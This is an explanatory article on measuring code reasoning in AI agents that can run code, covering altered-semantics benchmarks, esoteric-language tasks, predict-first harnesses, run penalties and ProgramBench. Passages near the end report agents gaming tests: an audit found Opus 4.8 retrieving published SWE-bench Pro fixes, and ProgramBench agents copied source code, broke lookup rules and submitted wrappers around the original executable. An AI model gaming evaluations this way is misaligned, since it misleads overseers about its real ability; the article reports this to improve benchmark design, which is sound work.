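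However, ordinary code sometimes requires following a changed meaning. Python lets programmers define what + does for their own data types, and Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which adding 10 and 3 gives 7. In the Django case from Ugare and Chandra's work, an agent wrongly assumed that format() had its usual meaning. An evaluator can report the results for swapped operators and new symbols separately, because only the swapped operators conflict with the meanings in the model's training data.

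In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used a task with a much shorter answer. The model predicts whether a C* program runs without error and, if not, which rule it breaks. The researchers made five faulty versions of each of 491 working programs, for a total of 2,946 programs including the originals. The faults were a break outside a loop, a continue outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder operation with a zero divisor, and an undeclared variable.

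The tests covered only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. On human-written programs, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols. On PLSemanticsBench, by contrast, swapped operators are usually the harder change.

The choice of faults probably explains the difference. Swapping the operators disguises only one of the five faults, the division by zero, which now appears as a multiplication. A model that ignored the new rules could still get roughly five-sixths of the programs right, or 83%. No model in the study scored above 81% with swapped operators, so these scores are poor evidence that any of them applied the new rules.

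### What tools did to EsoLang-Bench

Neither of these studies reports results for agents with tools. The best evidence about tools on a benchmark built on unfamiliar languages comes from two studies of EsoLang-Bench, in which models write new programs rather than predict the behavior of existing ones.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, for models to solve in five esoteric languages. People invent such languages as jokes or challenges, and few programs are written in them. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

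The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any esoteric language, and none solved a problem outside the easiest quarter. The prompts included the full language documentation, and in some conditions the models also received several rounds of feedback from an interpreter.

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, took part in both studies:

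| Language | What a program looks like | Best result from prompting | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, read in changing directions | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 2.5% | 100% |
| Unlambda | Functions without variables | 1.2% | Not tested |

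The agent averaged 99.7% over the four languages, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5.

Access to an interpreter was not the only difference between the studies:

| | Prompting study | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | At most five rounds of revision | Unlimited runs on inputs the agent chose, plus up to three graded submissions |
| Test cases | The feedback included inputs and expected outputs | The agent learned only how many tests it had passed |
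| Earlier work | Each problem started afresh | One session covered all 80 problems, and files carried over |
| Writing the program | The model wrote every character | The agent could write a script that produced the program |

The feedback in the prompting study showed the expected outputs, so in that respect it was more informative than the agents' feedback. The agents still did better, so the amount of information about the tests can't explain the gap. Access to an interpreter wasn't enough on its own. Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* project page describes an earlier trial in which OpenAI's Codex had interpreters as tools and solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

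### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents in the June study mostly wrote Python programs, called generators, to produce Brainfuck code rather than writing it by hand. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and their instructions hadn't suggested it.

A Brainfuck program works on a row of numbered cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. It has no variable names, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands > and < move the pointer, + and - change the current cell by 1, and brackets repeat what is between them until the current cell is 0. Starting from the first cell, the following program adds the second cell to the first:

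```
>[-<+>]<
```

The pointer moves right to the second cell. The loop then subtracts 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches 0. If the two numbers are five cells apart, each arrow has to become five arrows, and one missing arrow makes the result wrong. Numbers above 255 don't fit in a cell, so a program has to store each digit separately and carry digits as in written addition.

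A generator written in Python keeps track of the memory cells in a Brainfuck program. The agent gives the cells names such as "carry" and writes functions for moving, copying and adding, and the generator works out the arrow commands that move between cells. When asked to add two whole numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed the tests. It then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed, and it reused the same functions in later problems.

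Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by requiring agents to write the esoteric language directly. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98, but the requirement had little effect on Whitespace and Shakespeare. When agents could instead write generators in JavaScript or Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, so the benefit of generators didn't depend on Python.

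The ban also took away the agents' shell, which they could have used for other purposes, such as writing test scripts, so the 50-problem drop may overstate the importance of generators. But 29 problems is still far more than the 5 that GPT-5.4 solved in the prompting study, so generators don't explain the whole improvement over prompting.

The researchers also limited the Claude agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 code runs per problem in the provided interpreter. Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 5% in both languages even with unlimited runs.

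Even a limit of three runs would not protect an output-prediction test, because the agent needs only one run to get the answer. When the agent has to write a program instead, a run shows only whether the program works.

### An interpreter for the altered rules

Sharma and colleagues supplied an interpreter for each language. With the altered C* rules, an agent would have to make its own, but it would have everything it needs in the prompt. For the line from the earlier example, the essential part takes two lines of Python:

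```
rule = {"+": lambda x, y: x - y, "-": lambda x, y: x + y}
print(rule["-"](rule["+"](10, 3), 2))
```

The first line defines + as subtraction and - as addition. The second applies the rules to the example and prints 9. A complete interpreter also has to handle variables, conditions and loops, but C* has few constructs and its whole grammar fits on a page. An agent could do even less work by swapping the symbols back throughout the program and running the result as ordinary C, with small adjustments where C* differs from C.

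Thimmaiah and colleagues used interpreters to get the correct answers. For the small-step rules, they wrote one using ANTLR4, a tool for building programs that read code. For the K rules, they used the K framework, which can execute a language directly from its formal rules. An agent with the same software might only need to supply the rules from the prompt in the right format.

It is hard to invent rules so strange that an agent can't write an interpreter for them. To grade thousands of answers, an evaluator needs a program that computes the correct ones, and any rules precise enough for that program are also precise enough for an agent to implement. If the rules are vague, the questions no longer have definite answers. Complicated rules and a tight time limit could make writing an interpreter harder, but the score would then depend on how fast the agent can write one.

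Once an agent has an interpreter, the score is little evidence of whether it can follow a particular program. The 794-line programs that were so hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about as easy as the 19-line ones. The questions would also no longer be separate measurements, because the agent could use the same interpreter for all of them. A correct interpreter would get nearly every answer right, but one mistake in it may produce wrong answers for every program that depends on the affected rule. For example, Python's whole-number division rounds −7/2 down to −4, whereas C gives −3, and an agent that overlooked this difference could fail dozens of questions.

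If a transcript shows an agent running the program through an interpreter it wrote, that counts as running the code under test, as does running a rewritten copy of the program.

It is unclear how often agents would succeed at writing such an interpreter, because the C* studies tested models without tools and the June study tested agents that already had interpreters. The closest evidence is a small Befunge-98 simulator in the June study's materials, which Sharma and colleagues drew from the work of their strongest agents. It checks programs before submission, which suggests that such agents can write an interpreter for a simple but strange language. But it doesn't test altered rules, and a model may have seen Befunge-98's public documentation and existing interpreters in training. Sharma and colleagues suggest building an entirely new language for future tests. Models would not have seen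 that language before, but an agent could still write an interpreter for it.

### Interpreter writing as a skill of its own

Companies often have their own small languages for configuring software or describing data, and few examples appear in public code. An agent that can read such a language's rules and build working tools for it is useful, even if it can't trace a program unaided. Sharma and colleagues give this as a reason for testing agents on unfamiliar languages.

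Writing an interpreter can also be stronger evidence of understanding a language's semantics than tracing one program, because a correct interpreter has to get every rule right for every program, while a trace uses only the rules that apply in that run. However, it doesn't show that an agent can follow a long program step by step.

The June results suggest that agents differ greatly in a related skill, building tools for an unfamiliar language. The six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their average scores on the esoteric languages differed by up to 88.4 points. Written advice to use generators barely helped the weaker agents. When Sharma and colleagues also gave them a library of working helper functions, Sonnet went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Apparently, difficulty building the tools had limited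 these two agents more than not knowing the strategy.

To test how well an agent writes interpreters, an evaluator can give it a set of language rules, ask it to write an interpreter for them, and run that interpreter on programs the agent hasn't seen. The score should count correct rules as well as correct programs, since one faulty rule can make the interpreter run many programs incorrectly.

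## Can running be allowed and reasoning still be measured?

Bans on execution are hard to enforce, and agents can often work around missing packages and invented languages. An evaluator can instead let the agent run code and change what the test records. For example, the agent can predict the result before running the code, answer the same questions with and without execution, or be penalized for each run. The evaluator can also choose tasks in which running a program provides evidence but not the answer.

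### Predicting first, then running

In the "answer then check" class of transcript, the agent happens to state an answer before its first run. A harness can make every agent do so:

1. The harness shows the agent a program and an input but keeps the interpreter locked.
2. The agent submits a prediction, which it can't change later.
3. The harness unlocks the interpreter, and the agent runs whatever it likes and gives a final answer.
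4. The evaluator scores the prediction and the final answer separately.

The agent's prediction before it runs the code measures reasoning, and its final answer measures what it can find out with its tools. But an agent has little reason to work hard on a prediction it's about to check, so the prediction has to count toward its score.

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained software-repair agents with a rule of this kind. Before each command, the agent writes a short summary of the situation, a forecast of whether the next check will pass and whether the command will finish without an error, and a decision to trust the forecast or abstain. The harness then runs the command and compares the result with the forecast.

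A trusted forecast earns *α* points if it is right and loses *γ* points if it is wrong. The researchers choose a target accuracy *q*\* and set *γ* = *α·q*\*/(1 − *q*\*). With a target of 75%, a wrong forecast loses three times as many points as a right one earns, so trusting a forecast earns points on average only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty.

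During training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Ge and colleagues also trained a comparable model without forecasts, and tested both on repairs and, in text only, on CRUXEval:

| Test | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.0% | 57.2% |
| CRUXEval output prediction | 83.6% | 85.4% |
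| CRUXEval input prediction | 72.2% | 78.8% |

Training on execution traces greatly improved the small Code World Model's output predictions but not its repairs. Learning to forecast the results of its own commands seems to have improved this agent's repairs and, slightly, its output predictions.

The 69% is harder to interpret as a measure of reasoning because the agent chooses the commands whose results it forecasts. As it gets better at repairs, more of its tests should pass, so always forecasting "pass" would be right more often. An evaluator should therefore compare the agent's forecasts with a baseline that always predicts the most common result.

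The agent has also seen the results of its earlier commands. If a test has just failed and the agent has changed only a comment, it can predict another failure without tracing any code. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of machine-learning experiments, based on more than 2,600 records of real ones. Knowledge from past experiments in the same environment raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. To measure reasoning alone, the harness should ask about programs the agent hasn't run, lock the interpreter again for each question, and delete files left from earlier questions.

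Predictions are useful in themselves when a program takes a lot of compute to run. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two machine-learning programs written for the same task would score higher. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

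The models were 56.7% accurate when they had only the task and the code, and 61.3% accurate when they also had a written analysis of the data. Accuracy was 56.8% with an unrelated analysis, so the extra text helped only when it described the right data. The prediction task therefore tests knowledge of which methods suit which data as well as the ability to follow code. Zheng and colleagues also built an agent that uses such predictions to discard weak programs before running them. It reached its results six times faster than an agent that relied on running programs, and scored 6% better.

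Making an agent write predictions doesn't always improve its work. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent designed algorithms for finding patterns in DNA. Before each test it had to state a hypothesis and a numeric prediction, and afterwards it compared the prediction with the result. The full procedure scored lower than independent single attempts by the same model and used seven to eight times as many tokens. An agent's final score on a predict-first test may therefore differ from its score when working in its usual way.

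### The same questions with and without execution

An evaluator can avoid this interference by giving the agent the same questions in two sessions, one with execution and one without, and publishing both scores. The session without execution also gives *r*₁ from the earlier formula, the agent's reasoning accuracy on the questions where it would otherwise have run the code.

*E-Bench* is a recent example of the design, although it tests tool use rather than program understanding. Its 323 tasks take place in simulated versions of a gaming platform, a music service and a meeting planner. For example, a user might ask the agent to add every unavailable song in their favourites to a playlist. The agent has 25 to 33 tools for searching and changing the product's data, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

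The second version, E-Bench-Code, adds a tool that runs Python programs, which can call the other tools. These are the average success rates over three attempts for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Without code | Rank | With code | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.79% | 1 | 77.61% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.03% | 2 | 77.19% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.78% | 3 | 81.11% | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.10% | 4 | 69.24% | 4 |
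| GLM-5.2 | 52.32% | 5 | 60.99% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.62% | 9 | 62.54% | 6 |

All eleven models scored higher with code, by 3 to 20 points. Opus 4.8 moved from third place to first, so a reader who saw only one column would misjudge which model is best in the other setting.

The gains came largely from replacing long series of tool calls with short programs. The average number of calls per task fell from 60 to 16. Scores rose by 10.6 points on tasks that required filtering by several conditions and by 7.6 points on tasks that depended on exact judgements about limits or availability.

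The size of the gains is less certain than it appears in the table. *E-Bench* describes the two versions as using the same tasks. But for nine of the eleven models, the results with code give shares of tasks solved in at least one attempt and in all three attempts that are multiples of 1/284, not 1/323. The results with code therefore seem to leave out 39 tasks. If those tasks were harder than average, part of each gain comes from omitting them. A paired comparison should use only tasks that the model attempted in both conditions.

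In output prediction, nearly every agent should score about 99% with execution, so that score does little more than confirm that the harness works. Paired scores are more informative for input prediction and universal properties, where an agent still has work to do after running the code.

Both scores also need precise labels. "Without tools" would be wrong for the first column of the E-Bench results, because the agents had dozens of tools and lacked only the ability to run code. A useful label lists the available tools, the harness and the reasoning setting.

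The same design can measure the effect of other kinds of access. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing agent found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful SWE-bench Pro repairs, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, Opus's scores dropped sharply.

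Paired testing roughly doubles the cost, and the session without execution is reliable only to the extent that the ban on running code is enforced. An agent used to having an interpreter may also waste effort looking for one, as Claude Code did when it kept trying to run tests.

### Making each run cost something

An evaluator can also keep a single session and charge points for each run. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a run costs *c* points, and an answer based on a run is right 99% of the time. If the agent thinks its own answer has a probability *p* of being right, it expects *p* points from reasoning and 0.99 − *c* from running. It should therefore answer without running when

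*p* > 0.99 − *c*

Take four questions on which the agent's chances of being right by reasoning are 97%, 92%, 80% and 40%:

| Cost of a run | The agent should reason if it is more than | Questions it should run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% sure | All four | 3.96 |
| 0.05 | 94% sure | 92%, 80% and 40% | 3.79 |
| 0.10 | 89% sure | 80% and 40% | 3.67 |
| 0.30 | 69% sure | 40% | 3.38 |
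| 0.60 | 39% sure | None | 3.09 |

When the penalty for running code is small, the agent runs the code for hard questions and reasons about the easy ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered without running code still overstates its ability. The penalty would have to exceed 0.94 points to make the agent reason about a question it has only a 5% chance of getting right, and a penalty that large is almost the same as a ban.

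A penalty for running the code also rewards an agent for knowing when it is likely to be right. For example, two agents might each get 65% of the questions right by reasoning. One knows that it has a 95% chance on half of them and a 35% chance on the rest. If the penalty is 0.30 points, it reasons about the first half and runs the second, for an average of 0.82 points per question. The other agent can't tell the two halves apart and gives itself a 65% chance on every question, so it runs them all and averages 0.69. The two agents reason equally well, so the 0.13-point gap comes entirely from self-knowledge.

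Models are often poor at this. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studied agents that could gather more information, but each check multiplied the eventual reward by a factor below 1. In a simple game with a prize hidden in one of several boxes, the best strategy is to stop checking and choose a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds that factor. A small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow this strategy when given the probabilities.

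Agents did worse when they had to judge the probabilities themselves. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was about 62 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 3. In another task, agents had to load a data file whose format they could partly guess from its name, and they could test a guess before loading it. Even reinforcement learning with penalties built into the reward didn't teach them the best strategy, but supplying estimated probabilities helped. An agent may therefore run too much or too little code because it misjudges its chances of being right, even if it can weigh the penalties correctly.

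A fixed limit on runs requires less self-knowledge from the agent and gives a firmer bound on its reasoning. Suppose an agent may run only 40 of a benchmark's 800 programs and gets 85% of the questions right, or 680. If its runs always gave the right answer, they supplied at most 40 of the 680, so the agent would have got between 80% and 85% right by reasoning alone.

The limit has to cover the whole benchmark. A limit per question, like the caps in EsoLang-Bench, would still give the agent all the runs it needs for output prediction. The harness also has to count program executions instead of commands, because a single command could run all 800 programs.

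For short functions, any such price or limit is artificial, since a run takes milliseconds and may cost far less than a long chain of reasoning. Research experiments, by contrast, are expensive in practice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning research problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. The tested model chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent implements and runs them. The harness blocks Python interpreters and other commands that would let the tested model run experiments itself. The tested model's reasoning time doesn't count towards the 40 hours, but an attempt also ends after 120 hours of real time.

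The score is the computing time the best human expert on each problem needs to reach a result, divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% CI 1.15 to 4.37). A high score requires both predicting well which experiments are worth running and learning well from their results, and the score doesn't separate the two.

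### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Running a program reveals much less of the answer if the agent has to find the rule behind its outputs. Suppose an agent has the list function from the first section only as an executable, a file it can run but not read. It tries [2, 6, 1] and gets [2, 6, 1, 6, 6]. It might conclude that the program appends the second number once for each number after the first. That rule works for every list of up to three numbers but fails on [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], where the program appends 6, 3, 6 and 6. The agent has to think of trying longer lists, then use the results to find a better rule.

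*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets this kind of task with real software. The agent receives an executable and its user documentation, and has to write a program, in any language, that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task, run the agent's program and compare its behaviour with the original's.

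Under the rules, agents may work out the program's behaviour only by running it and reading its documentation. In early trials with internet access and no such rules, Claude Opus 4.5 identified one project, found its source code on GitHub and copied it. Agents in these trials also occasionally submitted a thin wrapper that called the original executable.

Yang and colleagues then allowed agents internet access but forbade them to look up the source. Nine AI judges read each transcript, and the researchers counted it as cheating only if a majority found a violation. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each on about a fifth, and GPT-5 mini on 1%.

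Most violations involved looking up source code, sometimes by downloading the project through a package manager. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for every model except GPT-5 mini. In one case, Sonnet read the source of libraries the original program used, though not the program's own source. Five judges called this cheating and four did not.

The researchers therefore decided to prevent copying instead of detecting it:

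- They blocked internet access.
- They let agents run the executable but not read its contents, so that decompiling tools (which turn executables back into source code) wouldn't work.
- They copied the executable into a fresh container, without files left over from building it.
- They replaced the project's history with a single anonymous entry.
- They deleted copies of the original executable before testing, which breaks any wrapper that depends on it.

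These measures may not have stopped every shortcut. Snorkel AI (2026) mentions that the ProgramBench team later reported agents gaming the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

At the launch on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models fully solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Six days later, Lieret (2026) announced the first full solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*.

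Later results report the average share of tests passed, which is much higher. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, compared harnesses in September, including one of their own that separates planning from the rest of the work:

| Model | Developer's own harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% (Codex) | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% (Claude Code) | 67.2% |

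Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is useful only for comparing models, because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. The ranking also depends on the harness, since GPT-5.5 ranks below Opus in the developers' own harnesses and above it in the new one.

ProgramBench lets agents run the program as often as they like without giving them the answer. Four of the models at launch spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running or inspecting the original program. However, the score combines how well an agent infers rules from examples with how well it writes a large program. It doesn't measure how well an agent can follow existing code, because the agent is given no code to read.

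An agent may also remember the source code of well-known software. To test this, the researchers required agents to use a different programming language from the original. Scores dropped for the two Claude Opus models, rose by 4.2 points for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the rest. The results don't settle whether agents relied on memory, especially as a model could translate code it remembers.

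### Predicting time and memory

Running a program can also fail to answer a question about how it behaves on another computer. The program may print the same result on two machines but take twice as long on one of them.

In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) had twelve models predict how 435 test runs from SWE-bench Verified projects would behave. Each model received the test and the project code the run would use, and replied once, without running anything. It predicted whether the test would pass and, if not, what error it would raise. It also estimated the running time and peak memory use, and ranked the functions and lines that would use the most time and the most memory.

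GPT-5.5 predicted failures much better than the other models. It caught 73.5% of them, and 98.7% of its failure predictions were right. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.84, while no other model scored above 0.60. Most other models predicted too often that tests would pass. GPT-5.4, for example, caught only 23.5% of the failures. The published rates imply that about 200 of the 435 runs failed, so predicting failure every time would have given an F1 score of 0.63, higher than every model except GPT-5.5.

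GPT-5.4 estimated both time and memory most accurately, but its estimates were still off by a factor of nearly four on average. Most models overestimated. Code World Model, despite its training on execution traces, was off by a factor of about 65 on time, partly because it answered zero milliseconds in 247 cases. No model included the most time-consuming function in its top five in more than 17% of cases.

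If an agent could run these tests on a different machine, it would get some of the answers directly:

| What the model predicts | What a run on another machine should provide |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, and the type of error | The answer, if the software versions match and the test doesn't depend on timing |
| Peak memory | A close estimate, if the software versions match |
| Functions and lines that use the most time or memory | Most of the ranking, though close ones may change places |
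| Running time | A starting point that needs adjusting |

Bogomolov and Zharov measured the correct values in SWE-bench's containers. An agent with the same container would have the same software versions, but not necessarily the same hardware.

To estimate a program's running time on another machine, the agent would have to work out why the program takes as long as it does. Suppose a test takes 8 seconds on the agent's machine, and the other machine's processor is half as fast. If the code shows that the test spends 5 of those seconds waiting for a timer, only the other 3 double, and the right estimate is 11 seconds. Doubling the whole time would give 16. A question like this could measure reasoning even when the agent has an interpreter. One weakness is that running times vary between runs, so the evaluator has to accept a range of answers. That range has to exclude 16 seconds, or an agent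 could get credit without reading the code.
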